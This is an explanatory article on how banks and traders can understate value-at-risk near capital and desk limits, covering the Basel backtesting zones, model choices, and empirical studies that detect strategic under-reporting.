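# How banks and traders understate risk near their limits, and how to detect and prevent it

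## Why a bank or trader near a limit may understate risk

Banks that trade bonds, currencies, shares and derivatives estimate every day how much those positions could lose. Supervisors use the estimate to set the bank's required capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Management uses a similar estimate to cap the risk each trading desk may take, a desk being a group of traders with its own limits and its own profit and loss. Both the bank and the desk can influence the estimate that constrains them, because the bank builds the model used to set its capital, and the desk picks its positions and knows when they will be measured.

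### Value-at-risk and the capital it sets

The usual estimate is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. Losses should exceed the one-day 99% VaR on 1 trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. Suppose a portfolio's daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of $21.5 million. Losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days, so the one-day 99% VaR is 2.33 × $21.5 million, or about $50 million.

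The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, part of a 1998 manual for bank examiners, defines VaR as an estimated maximum loss at a given level of probability. The word "maximum" can mislead, because losses can exceed VaR, and VaR does not measure by how much. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Danielsson, 2000) gives the example of a VaR of 1 million, which is consistent with a worst possible loss of either 1.1 million or 100 million.

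VaR became a basis for capital in January 1996, when the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes international banking standards, allowed banks to use internal models: their own risk models, subject to a supervisor's approval. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) puts the charge at the higher of two figures, the previous day's VaR and three times the average daily VaR of the preceding sixty business days. The VaR in this formula covers ten trading days, since losses can build up for longer than a day. Most banks reached the ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of 10, on the reasoning that independent daily moves partly cancel, so that risk grows more slowly than time. For the example portfolio, with a steady VaR:

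$50 million × √10 × 3 ≈ $474 million

Both multipliers are rough. The square-root rule holds if returns are normal, independent from day to day and equally volatile throughout, but Danielsson objects that real returns break all three conditions. The Committee defended the factor of 3 as a cushion for the models' weaknesses, arguing that extreme moves are more common than a normal distribution implies, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and many models value options crudely. Danielsson calls the factor arbitrary. Under the formula, a bank short of capital can cut its requirement by about $9.50 for every dollar it takes off one-day VaR.

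Under the current Basel rules, banks compute modelled capital from a different measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the days beyond a chosen percentile. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets that percentile at 97.5 and calibrates the measure to a period of market stress. Backtesting under these rules, which means checking a model against later losses, still compares each day's result with a one-day 99% VaR.

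### Desk limits and stop-loss limits

A bank sets its trading desks' limits itself. Under the Federal Reserve manual, senior management and the board approve the overall limit structure, and the bank then divides the limits among business units and individual traders. Control staff who are fully independent of the trading area monitor exposures against the limits. Before exceeding a limit, a trader needs at least oral approval from senior managers outside the trading area. The Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk* adds a review of each desk's limits by senior management at least once a year, and daily reports of exposures and breaches.

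Li, Petrasek and Tian (2025), in *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market*, use supervisory data on 18 desks that make markets in US government bonds at ten large banks. Limit use, a desk's VaR divided by its VaR limit, averaged about 30%. The average VaR was $4.2 million and the average limit was $12.2 million. On any given day, a limit had a 99.5% chance of staying the same, and an increase required approval at several levels of management. Li and colleagues explain that banks set such limits because traders typically receive a share of the profits but do not have to absorb large losses, which would give them an incentive to take reckless positions if there were no cap.

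Independent control staff make it harder for a desk to understate its risk, but they are less effective at stopping the bank from understating its own, because they work for the bank. A modelling choice that makes a desk's risk look lower also lowers the bank's capital requirement, which benefits the whole firm. The Federal Reserve instructs examiners in its manual to check that the way a bank pays its risk staff doesn't conflict with their job.

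Many banks also set a stop-loss limit, which is a cumulative loss over a day, a week or a month at which senior management has a trader's position hedged or closed. It restrains a desk that has already lost money, whatever its VaR, whereas a VaR limit restrains a desk that could lose a lot, even if it has lost nothing so far. A trader near a VaR limit therefore wants the risk model to produce a smaller figure, but one near a stop-loss limit wants a higher valuation of the positions or a quick gain that wins the money back.

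### Saving now and paying later

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, explain that a bank that understates its risk saves capital today but may face a higher capital charge later. This happens only if trading losses exceed the reported VaR often enough for the supervisor to raise the multiplier, from 3 to at most 4 under the 1996 rules.

Suppose the bank reports a VaR of $45 million for the example portfolio when the true figure is $50 million. After sixty business days of this understatement, its required capital is $47 million lower. The understatement also raises the chance that a given day's loss exceeds the reported VaR from 1% to about 1.8%. The bank still has roughly a 30% chance of getting through a quarter of 63 trading days without such a loss, compared with 53% for an honest bank, so a quarter without one gives the supervisor very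 little evidence that the reported VaR is accurate.

If the losses do come and the multiplier goes all the way to 4 while the bank is still reporting $45 million, required capital is $569 million. That is $95 million more than honest reporting would have required, a penalty twice the size of the saving. If capital costs the same at both dates, and the saving and the penalty last equally long, understating pays only when the chance of the penalty is below one half. But capital does not cost the same at both dates. If a dollar of new equity costs twice as much today as it will when the penalty falls due, understating breaks even when the penalty is certain and pays whenever there is any chance of avoiding it.

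This arithmetic leaves out closer supervision, compliance costs and damage to the bank's reputation, all of which strengthen the deterrent. It also assumes the top multiplier, which a 10% understatement would seldom trigger, and that assumption makes the deterrent look stronger than it is. The exact figures matter less than how the trade-off changes when capital is scarce. Begley and colleagues argue that raising equity costs a bank most when it has little of it, so a bank short of capital has more reason to take the immediate saving. Delay adds to the temptation, because the bank may have rebuilt its capital or markets may have recovered by the time the supervisor reacts, and the understatement may never come to light. Begley and colleagues also say the temptation should be weak when managers expect the capital shortage to last or think detection very likely. A bank that fears its lenders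 will pull out has a reason to look safer to them as well as to the supervisor.

A desk with a VaR limit faces a similar choice over a shorter period. A lower risk figure doesn't help a desk using 30% of its limit, which can already make every trade it wants, but at 98% the same reduction determines whether the next trade can go ahead. A desk can also run out of room without trading, since VaR rises when markets become more volatile. If volatility doubles overnight, a desk at 60% of its limit goes to 120%. It can then sell, perhaps at a poor price, ask for a higher limit, or accept a breach, which Li and colleagues assume damages traders' reputations or costs them money. Its other option is to lower the measured figure without reducing its risk.

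The length of the measuring period affects what an investigator should expect to find. Because the 1996 formula averages over sixty days, a 10% understatement on a single day cuts required capital by less than $1 million. A bank that wants capital relief has to understate its risk for weeks, and a persistent bias leaves evidence. The bank checks desk limits daily, so a trader may need only one well-timed low figure.

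### Different acts with the same result

People use "gaming a risk figure" to mean different things, and a check that catches one kind of gaming can miss another.

A bank can understate its risk by reporting a lower VaR for the same positions. It can do this without making a false entry, because VaR depends on the bank's own judgements about volatility and correlation. A bank that estimates volatility from a calm period gets a lower VaR than one whose data include a crash, which is partly why the 1996 rules required at least a year of data. Banks still have wide leeway. Danielsson held that for a one-day VaR of 1 million, a ten-day VaR of 1.5 million is as plausible as one of 6 million. For the example portfolio, that means a ten-day VaR anywhere from $75 million to $300 million. A bank that wants a low VaR can therefore choose one and still defend it, but because a bank could also reach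 the same figure honestly, a low VaR alone doesn't show that the bank meant to understate its risk.

Alternatively, a bank or trader can report risk accurately but lower it only while it is being measured. The Basel Committee's 1996 *Overview* lists as one weakness of VaR that it is typically based on end-of-day positions and ignores the risk of trading within the day. A desk can carry $80 million of risk at noon, cut it to $45 million by the close and rebuild it the next morning. The report then correctly shows $45 million, and a perfect model would produce the same figure. This is usually called window dressing when the measurement falls on a reporting date, such as the end of a quarter.

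A bank can also hold positions that the measure does not capture. The number is again correct, but this time the positions stay on the books all day and all year. In Danielsson's example, the bank with a $50 million VaR wants to report $40 million. Using options, it buys protection against any loss beyond $40 million and pays for it by selling protection against losses beyond $50 million. Losses that would have fallen between $40 million and $50 million now stop at $40 million, so the bank loses more than that on only 1 day in 100, and its 99% VaR is $40 million.

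The bank bears the cost on the remaining days. Protection that starts at $50 million is cheap because it seldom pays out, so the bank must sell about 3.6 units for each unit it buys, if each contract is priced at its expected payout under the same bell curve. A $60 million loss then becomes $76 million, and a $70 million loss becomes $112 million. Reported risk has fallen by a fifth, while some of the worst losses have grown by more than half. Danielsson notes that a bank would be within its rights to do this, since the rule controls a single point of the distribution. He grants that the example is stylised, because no bank knows its extreme losses exactly, but he thinks a workable version would not be hard to build. Using expected shortfall removes the reward for the trade, because at the 97.5th percentile it is about $50 million both before and after.

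### Goodhart's law

The general idea behind these cases is older than VaR. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, gave a paper called *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, about how central banks steer the economy through the growth of the money supply. He suggested that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is now known as Goodhart's law, and people usually cite it in a looser form: a measure tends to lose its meaning once someone uses it as a target.

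Danielsson applied the law to finance. The 2000 working paper includes the corollary that a risk model "breaks down when used for its intended purpose". The journal version, *The Emperor has no clothes* (Danielsson, 2002), applies the argument to regulation, where VaR may give misleading information about risk and may in some cases increase it.

The option trade is one way for that to happen. Danielsson gives more space to another, in which nobody manipulates anything. Before the Russian crisis of 1998, many institutions measured risk with similar models fitted to several quiet years. When the crisis came, volatility in some assets jumped from 16 to 40 and pushed many firms over their risk limits at once. They sold the same assets to get back under the limits, prices fell further, and the models' assumptions about normal markets no longer held. Danielsson leaves open how much regulation was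 to blame, since banks with similar incentives and models might have sold together anyway.

The 1998 episode shows why it is hard to tell from a bank's figures whether it understated its risk deliberately. VaR can fail badly in a crisis because a bank short of capital understated its risk, or because an honest bank estimated its model on data from calm markets. A capital shortage at the time doesn't show which happened, since banks tend to be short of capital in crises.

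## Checking reported value-at-risk against later losses

A reported VaR is a forecast, so it can be tested against later losses. An exception is a day when the trading loss exceeds the reported VaR, and a bank whose figures are too low will eventually have too many exceptions. To tell deliberate understatement from an honest mistake, researchers have looked at what came before the exceptions, such as a fall in the bank's own capital or a jump in volatility that surprised every bank.

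### Counting exceptions

Each evening the bank computes VaR from its closing positions, and the next evening it compares that figure with the day's trading result. The supervisor counts the exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded VaR, over the last 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate 99% VaR produces 2.5 exceptions on average in that period. Under the 1996 Basel rules, a bank with 0 to 4 exceptions is in the green zone and keeps the basic capital multiplier of 3. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier is 3.4, 3.5, 3.65, 3.75 or 3.85, depending on the number of exceptions. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4.

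The zones also change how the supervisor treats the bank. In the yellow zone, as Begley and colleagues explain, the bank must prove that its model is fundamentally sound, and the supervisor may ask for detailed data on its exposures and intraday trading. In the red zone, the supervisor considers the model inaccurate and, in extreme cases, can make the bank use a punitive standard formula instead.

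For the example portfolio, reporting $45 million instead of the true $50 million means exceptions on 1.8% of days, or 4.5 a year. The same bell curve gives the chance of ending a year in each zone, if exceptions are independent from day to day:

| VaR understated by | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 52% | 46% | 2% |
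| 20% | 7.8 | 11% | 63% | 26% |

An honest bank leaves the green zone in about one year in nine. A bank that understates its VaR by 10% leaves it in about half of years, and one that understates by 20% leaves it in about eight years in nine. If one bank in ten understated by 10% and the rest were honest, only about a third of the banks outside the green zone in a given year would be understating. A supervisor needs about five years of daily results to catch a 10% understatement four times in five while wrongly accusing an honest bank one time in twenty, and the bank's model and portfolio will probably have changed over that period.

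Assuming that trading results follow a normal distribution overstates the test's ability to detect understated risk. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined daily trading results at six large US banks and found far more extreme days than a normal distribution implies. With a fat-tailed distribution, such as a Student t with four degrees of freedom, a 20% understatement produces an average of 5 exceptions a year instead of 7.8, and the bank stays in the green zone 44% of the time.

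Customer fees can hide an understated VaR. Trading results in Berkowitz and O'Brien's data include these fees, while VaR covers only the positions. Suppose the example bank earns $10 million a day in fees. Its positions must then lose $60 million before its trading result shows a $50 million loss, so with an accurate VaR of $50 million it would have about 0.7 exceptions a year. If it reports a VaR of $40 million, a 20% understatement, it would have 2.5, the number expected from an accurate model. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) note in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* that US banks have had to exclude such income from the comparison since 2013. Older exception counts are therefore too low, by an amount that differs from bank to bank.

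Counting exceptions also leaves out the size of each loss. Global Trading's *JP Morgan, BofA, Morgan Stanley lost $473m on six trading days* (2025) reports that JP Morgan had two exceptions in the last quarter of 2024, with losses of $164 million and $67 million. Its VaR at the end of that quarter was $64 million. If the VaR was similar on both days, the smaller loss was just above the forecast and the larger was more than two and a half times the forecast, but each counted as one exception.

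### Whether exceptions follow a fall in capital

Begley and colleagues addressed the shortage of data by pooling data from many banks. They searched the quarterly and annual filings of 41 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Sixteen commercial banks disclosed both a 99% VaR and the number of exceptions each quarter, which gave 497 bank-quarters, or roughly 31,000 trading days.

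A quarter of 63 trading days should produce 0.63 exceptions on average. The sample average of 0.54 was close to that because VaR was too high in the calm years and too low in the crisis, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. Banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013.

The main test relates a bank's equity at the start of a quarter to its exceptions during that quarter. It uses exceptions rather than the level of VaR because a bank short of capital may take more or less risk without misreporting it. If the example bank doubles all its positions, its losses double, but an honestly reported VaR also doubles, from $50 million to $100 million, so losses still exceed it on 1 day in 100. A riskier portfolio therefore should not raise the number of exceptions if the model measures the new risk as well as the old. It might not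 do so if a bank short of capital moved into products it did not know how to model. Begley and colleagues think this unlikely because the split of trading risk between interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities stayed fairly stable. But those categories are broad, and a bank can take on a new kind of interest-rate risk without changing the split.

The regression uses fixed effects, which give each bank and each quarter its own baseline. The bank baselines remove lasting differences in modelling skill or caution, and the quarter baselines remove shocks that hit all banks equally. The regression then tests whether a bank has more exceptions than usual for that bank when its equity has dropped, after allowing for how other banks did in the same quarter. It also controls for the bank's size and profits and for volatility in four markets.

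Begley and colleagues find that a fall of one standard deviation in equity goes with 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the sample average. The result is significant at the 1% level, and at the 3% level when they allow for errors that are related within each bank, although 16 banks are few for that calculation. In this sample, one standard deviation is a large fall, cutting the ratio of equity to assets by about two-fifths, for example from the median of 5.2% to 3.2%. By the same estimate, a fall from 5.2% to 4.7% goes with about a quarter of an extra exception, too small an increase to detect at a single bank.

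Equity here means book equity divided by total assets. Begley and colleagues avoided the regulatory capital ratio because it is calculated partly from reported VaR. A bank that understates its VaR therefore reports a better regulatory ratio, which distorts the relationship they wanted to measure. When they used the regulatory ratio instead, the estimate fell to about 0.4 exceptions. The smaller estimate could come from this distortion, or from a weaker incentive to understate VaR in response to the regulatory ratio, which is the ratio supervisors enforce.

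The researchers translate their main estimate into an understatement of roughly 20%. The bell-curve arithmetic gives a similar answer, since a 20% understatement adds about 1.3 exceptions a quarter. An understatement of that size would have saved banks a fifth of their capital charge for trading risk. In 2008 that charge averaged $1.67 billion, or 4.1% of the banks' tier 1 capital (the core of their loss-absorbing funds), so the average bank would have saved about $330 million, or 0.8% of its tier 1 capital. The bank for which trading risk mattered most would have saved about 2.7%.

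The relationship was also stronger among banks that should have had more incentive to understate risk. It was concentrated among banks whose trading books were large relative to their equity before the crisis, and it nearly doubled when a bank's share price had dropped at least 5% in the previous quarter, a drop that makes new equity expensive to raise. Both patterns fit strategic understatement, but they also fit banks being caught by surprise by the crisis, because banks with big trading books had more to lose from a bad model, and investors sell the shares of banks in trouble.

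### The jump at the yellow zone

Begley and colleagues therefore looked for a point where the incentive changes abruptly but the quality of the model should not, and chose the boundary between the green and yellow zones. For a bank with four exceptions, the fifth raises the multiplier by 0.4 and prompts questions from the supervisor. A bank already in the yellow zone is answering those questions, and its next exception raises the multiplier by only another 0.1 to 0.15, so it has less to lose from understating risk again. But a model with four past exceptions is probably about as good as one with three or five.

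To predict whether a bank would be green or yellow, the researchers added about one exception to its total for the previous three quarters. Banks with three or fewer past exceptions would stay green, and those with four to eight would end up yellow. The green group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter and the yellow group 2.38. Among banks closest to the boundary, with two to seven past exceptions, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. Low equity was also associated with a larger increase in exceptions in the yellow group than in the green group. The researchers found nothing comparable when they drew the boundary at other, arbitrary numbers of past exceptions.

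The idea is clever, but there is little data to test it. The yellow group has 24 observations, against 392 in the green group. The comparison closest to the boundary uses 67 observations, from which the regression must also estimate a baseline for every bank and every quarter. In that comparison, the jump at the boundary is no longer distinguishable from zero, although low equity still has a stronger effect in the yellow group. We would also expect a gap between the groups even if banks were not acting strategically, because exceptions come in clusters and a bank with five in the past nine months is likely to be in the middle of one. Only a sudden jump at the boundary would point to incentives, and 24 observations are too few to tell a jump from a steep slope with much confidence.

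### Models that adapted too slowly

An honest bank can have a run of exceptions because its model adjusts slowly. Three of the five large US banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied used a standard method called historical simulation. The bank takes today's positions, works out what they would have gained or lost on each day of the past few years, and sets VaR so that the loss would have exceeded it on 1% of those days. The five banks used between one and five years of history, about three on average.

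With three years of history, or 750 days, VaR is close to the loss on the seventh or eighth worst day. If volatility then doubles and stays there, VaR is half what it should be, and losses exceed it on about 12% of days. New bad days enter the history one at a time, so after a full quarter VaR has risen by less than a fifth, and losses still exceed it on more than 8% of days. If returns follow a bell curve and positions stay the same, the bank will have six or seven exceptions in that first quarter and leave the green zone, even though it has not changed its assumptions.

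O'Brien and Szerszen's daily data look much like this. The five banks had almost no exceptions before June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to collapse. Afterwards, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. These rates amount to 7 to 25 exceptions a year. The size of the banks' gains and losses changed mostly from day to day and week to week, while their VaRs changed over periods longer than a quarter and took months to catch up.

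O'Brien and Szerszen fitted a GARCH model to each bank's own trading results to see whether a better forecast was possible. GARCH forecasts tomorrow's volatility from today's forecast and the size of today's surprise, so it reacts to a shock within days. The model used no information about the bank's positions, which should have been a serious disadvantage. In the crisis it still had more exceptions than it should have, but fewer than the banks' own models, and the GARCH model's exceptions did not cluster.

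The banks could therefore have done better with a well-known tool, but their use of a slow model does not by itself show that they wanted to hold less capital. A slow model delays the rise in capital requirements when risk increases, but it also delays the fall when risk declines. In *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) extended the study past the crisis and found that the banks' VaRs were then too high again. A bank that chose its model purely to save capital would have dropped it at that point.

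A slow method doesn't fully explain why VaR performed worse at some banks than at others. Two of the three better-performing banks used standard historical simulation, and so did one of the two worst. At the two worst banks, VaR rose very slowly throughout the crisis despite continuing large losses. The banks' capital might explain the difference, but O'Brien and Szerszen did not test for it, and they kept the banks anonymous.

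### Banks that overstated their risk

Most studies find that banks report VaRs that are too high in ordinary years, which they would not do if saving capital were always their main concern. Berkowitz and O'Brien followed six banks from January 1998 to March 2000. At four of them, the average VaR was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1 day in 100. Over about 500 trading days, losses should have exceeded VaR about five times at each bank, but only one bank had more than three such losses.

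Five of the banks had exceptions over the whole period, nearly all of them between August and October 1998, during the Russian crisis. In those three months, VaR from a GARCH model was 80% to 250% higher than in the previous three months at four of the five banks. The banks' own VaRs ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher. Their figures were too high in calm markets and hardly moved in a crisis, the same pattern seen in 2007 to 2009.

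Studies of other samples found similar results for the calm years. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) studied six Canadian banks from 1999 to 2005 and found that the banks' VaRs were too conservative. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis* (Tran, Gilder and Joseph) reached the same conclusion for seven banks between 2001 and 2014.

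Part of the overstatement arises because the trading results include fee income, which makes an accurate VaR look too high. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, adds that banks have a motive to overstate VaR, because supervisors penalise them for too many exceptions but not for too few. A bank with plenty of capital may accept a somewhat higher capital requirement so that it never has to explain an exception. Begley and colleagues suggest the same reason for the low exception counts in the early years of their data.

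On this account, the same calculation about capital could lead a bank to overstate risk in calm years and understate it in a crisis. The bank keeps a cushion in its VaR while capital is cheap and uses it up when capital becomes scarce. But a model that adjusts slowly produces the same pattern without any such motive, so the pattern alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

The cushion also limits what a backtest can find. Before the crisis, the average VaR at the banks O'Brien and Szerszen studied was roughly twice the true figure. If daily profits and losses were normally distributed, a bank in that position could cut its reported VaR by 20% and still expect only one exception in about forty years. An absence of exceptions in calm years is therefore no evidence that banks aren't lowering their reported figures.

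### How far the design answers the objections

The fixed effects rule out the simplest alternative explanations for the main estimate. Bank fixed effects account for banks that are consistently bad at modelling or consistently cautious, and quarter fixed effects account for shocks that raise exceptions equally at every bank.

A shock that hits some banks harder than others can cause low equity followed by exceptions, even if no bank deliberately understates its risk. Suppose one bank holds far more mortgage securities than the rest. Prices fall, and the losses reduce its equity. The next quarter, prices become even more volatile before the bank's VaR has caught up with the last shock, and it has a string of exceptions. A single bad bet caused both the low equity and the exceptions.

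Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways. Leaving out 2007, when the surprise was greatest, lowered the estimate from 1.17 exceptions to about 1.1. Leaving out the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, lowered it to about 1.0, as did controlling for how strongly each bank's share price moved with the stock market and with mortgage securities. When they added the previous quarter's exceptions, as a sign that a bank's model was already failing, the estimate fell to about 0.9 and remained significant.

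These checks make the innocent explanation less likely but don't rule it out. Leaving out 2007 helps only if banks had corrected their models by 2008, and O'Brien and Szerszen found that VaRs were still climbing slowly until late 2008. In early 2008, most of the data in a model with three years of history still came from calm markets. A bank's share price also reflects its loans and all its other business, so it is a crude guide to what was in the trading book.

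The exceptions are also concentrated in a few banks and quarters. At least three-quarters of the bank-quarters had none. UBS, Credit Suisse and Deutsche Bank account for 88 of the 497 bank-quarters but more than half of the exceptions, even though Begley and colleagues capped the most extreme values, including a quarter in which UBS had 25. To check that the result did not depend on a handful of banks, they ran the regression separately for each bank and found the expected sign at 70% of them, or about 11 of 16. If either sign were equally likely at each bank, at least 11 would have the expected sign about one time in ten.

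The result depends on a single crisis, an objection the researchers could not answer. Without the period from the third quarter of 2007 through the fourth quarter of 2009, the full regression gives an estimate indistinguishable from zero. This may mean that banks understate risk only when they are desperately short of capital. It may also mean that exceptions in calm years are too rare for the test to work, or that the whole result comes from how unevenly one crisis hit 16 banks. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

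In the one severe crisis for which there is good evidence, VaR figures proved least reliable at the banks whose equity had fallen furthest below its usual level. Someone deciding whether to rely on a bank's VaR can use this finding without knowing whether banks understated their risk deliberately. Accusing a particular bank of doing so would require evidence other than exception counts.

### Later samples and later shocks

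Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, used a larger sample of 19 banks from 2002 to 2016, a period that includes a rule change outside a crisis. In 2013 the United States revised its capital rules for trading risk to capture that risk better. Afterwards US banks reported lower risk and had more exceptions. Understatement would produce this combination, and Sizova takes it as a sign that banks can still hide risk despite the reforms. But in 2013 US banks also had to stop counting fee income in the results they compare with VaR. That change alone would have raised the number of exceptions, even if banks reported their risk as before. It cannot explain the lower reported risk, although calmer markets after the crisis might.

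The pandemic brought far more exceptions. Risk.net's *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* reports that US banks had a record 207 in the first quarter of 2020, and that regulators largely disregarded them because of the emergency. Bank of America alone had seven, according to *Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches*, while an accurate model would average 0.63 a quarter.

The next peak came in the second quarter of 2025, when new US tariffs unsettled markets and US banks had 34 exceptions. *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* records two exceptions each at BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank in April. Deutsche Bank's two brought its 250-day count to four, the most allowed in the green zone. JP Morgan's multiplier rose to 3.5, the level for six exceptions. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* cites bankers who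 called exceptions a fact of life in such volatile markets.

The same article reports that US banks earned record trading revenues in that quarter. Those revenues make a desperate shortage of capital unlikely, and they suggest that a sudden shock can cause exceptions without one. Capital may still have had some influence. Testing that would require repeating Begley and colleagues' comparison using each bank's equity at the start of the quarter.

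Exceptions have remained common in 2026. Goldman Sachs had three in the first quarter, which pushed its multiplier above 3 for the first time in more than a decade, according to *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*. The number of exceptions at US banks more than doubled in the third quarter, and *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* (Buttle, 2026) reports higher multipliers for both banks.

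For such episodes, Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average of all banks in the same quarter and looking more closely at banks far above it. In the second quarter of 2025, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan had two exceptions each and Morgan Stanley had one. A difference of one exception could easily be due to chance, so these counts give no reason to look more closely at any one of the three. When a bank does stand out, the next thing to check is its equity at the start of the quarter.

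A supervisor with the bank's daily trading results can also fit a GARCH model to them, as Berkowitz and O'Brien did. If that model also had a run of exceptions, the market probably changed too quickly for a reasonable forecast to keep up. If it adjusted in time and the bank's VaR did not, the supervisor has good reason to ask the bank why its VaR stayed low.

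## Checking model choices and model changes made under pressure

A bank whose VaR stays low while its losses mount can often answer that it followed its approved model. The reviewer then has to check which modeling choices determine the VaR figure and when the bank made them. Unlike counting exceptions, this check doesn't require waiting for losses, because the reviewer can run two methods on the same day's positions and compare the figures immediately.

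### Three choices that move the figure

The 1996 rules let a bank choose how to simulate possible losses, how to calculate ten-day VaR, and how many years of prices to use beyond the one-year minimum. Each choice can change the VaR of an unchanged portfolio by about 10%, and sometimes by far more.

Historical simulation applies past days' market moves to today's positions. If the bank uses one year of prices, it has only 250 scenarios, so the 99% VaR depends on the second or third worst of them. Even if the market's behaviour never changed, chance would typically make that estimate about 10% too high or too low, which is $5 million for the example portfolio with its VaR of $50 million. The main alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of hypothetical days from a statistical model of the market. It should usually give a higher figure, because it can include combinations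 of moves that did not occur in the past year and calculate what options would lose in them. But the result depends on the statistical model, and one based on a bell curve can miss extreme moves that historical simulation would include if its price record contained a crash.

A bank can calculate the ten-day figure by applying the square-root rule, which assumes independent daily moves and gives $158 million for the example portfolio, or by measuring ten-day losses directly. Direct measurement would give about $144 million if moves tend to reverse slightly, with a correlation of −0.1 between one day and the next, and about $173 million if they tend to continue, with a correlation of +0.1. Direct measurement is less precise because a year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods. It also assumes that the bank holds the same positions for all ten days, which an active trading desk does not.

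The length of the price history can matter most. Suppose the example portfolio goes through one crisis year, in which volatility doubles, and then three calm years. A bank that uses only the latest year of prices reports a VaR of $50 million, while a bank that uses all four years reports about $76 million. If the crisis year is instead the most recent, the first bank reports $100 million and the second still reports about $76 million. A longer history therefore raises the reported VaR in calm markets and lowers it in a crisis. A bank that lengthens its history when a crisis hits and shortens it afterwards lowers its figure both times. It can defend the first change by arguing that more data give a steadier estimate, and the second by arguing that recent data are more relevant.

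### What 17 banks chose

Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, a 2024 conference draft, looked for these choices in the public reports of 17 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2019. They then compared each bank's VaR and exceptions with the choices it had disclosed, allowing for its size and profits and for market volatility. They conclude that reported risk can be 10% to 50% lower depending on the choice. These are their most cautious estimates for VaR, with the matching estimates for exceptions:

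| Choice | Reported VaR | Exceptions | Main source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo instead of other methods | 10% higher | 55% fewer | Banks that switched method |
| Ten-day VaR scaled up from one day | 13% higher | 70% fewer | Banks that changed what they disclosed |
| More than one year of prices | 50% higher | 38% more | Differences between banks |

The VaR percentages come from a regression on the logarithm of VaR, which makes large gaps look smaller than they are. In ordinary percentages, banks with long price histories reported about 68% more VaR than banks with the one-year minimum, so the banks with the minimum reported about 40% less.

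The Monte Carlo result is the most believable of the three because the increase in VaR is consistent with the drop in exceptions. Under a bell curve, a 10% higher VaR should cut exceptions by about half, close to what the researchers found. But the result rests on seven banks that used Monte Carlo in some quarters and not in others, and the VaR estimate is significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers compared different banks in the same quarter, those using Monte Carlo reported VaR about a fifth higher but had just as many exceptions, as one would expect if they held riskier positions.

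The holding-period result is harder to accept. Exceptions depend only on the one-day VaR, so how a bank calculates its ten-day VaR should not affect the count. A 70% difference suggests that the comparison reflects some other difference between the banks. The researchers classified banks by whether they published a ten-day figure, which does not always show how they calculated it, and US banks have had to calculate one explicitly since 2013. The draft's introduction and results also contradict each other about how low-equity banks make this choice.

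The largest estimate, for price history, compares one group of banks with another, because only Morgan Stanley changed its history length during the period. The long-history group included Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which trade heavily for their size, and the regression controls for total assets but not directly for the size of the trading book. If a longer history had only raised VaR by 68% on the same positions, exceptions should have almost disappeared, yet the long-history banks had more of them. Mariathasan and colleagues attribute this to the crisis, when older, calmer data kept VaR low, and the difference in exceptions is no longer statistically significant when they leave out 2008 and 2009. Even so, part of the gap in VaR probably reflects real differences in risk.

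In the in-press version of *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) found that banks with softer simulation methods reported lower market risk to the regulator but had higher actual market risk. If this finding holds up, safer portfolios cannot explain these banks' lower figures.

None of the choices noticeably changed a bank's chance of a capital penalty. The average bank had 0.35 exceptions a quarter, and a bank needs about 1.25 a quarter to leave the green zone, so it could choose a lenient method in most years and still pass its backtest.

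Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choice, on average across the three choices. The researchers interpret this as strategic, which fits what Begley and colleagues found about exceptions. But most banks kept the same simulation method and price history for years, so the several hundred quarterly observations provide less evidence than their number suggests. Cost may also explain some of the difference. Monte Carlo is harder to build and run, and less than a third of the sample still used it by 2020, so a bank short of money could have dropped it for the same reason other banks did.

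### Changes that supervisors approved

Some model changes need a supervisor's approval, and the banks disclosed 252 of these between 2002 and 2019. About 60% lowered required capital. Low-equity banks were no more likely than others to have a looser model approved, but they were 12% to 14% less likely to move to a tighter one.

Mariathasan and colleagues suggest that weak banks asked for looser models more often and supervisors turned them down. But the researchers could see only the approvals, so it is equally possible that weak banks didn't ask more often. They also found that the models of low-equity and high-equity banks became more alike where there were more supervisors per bank, which gives some support to the idea that supervision matters.

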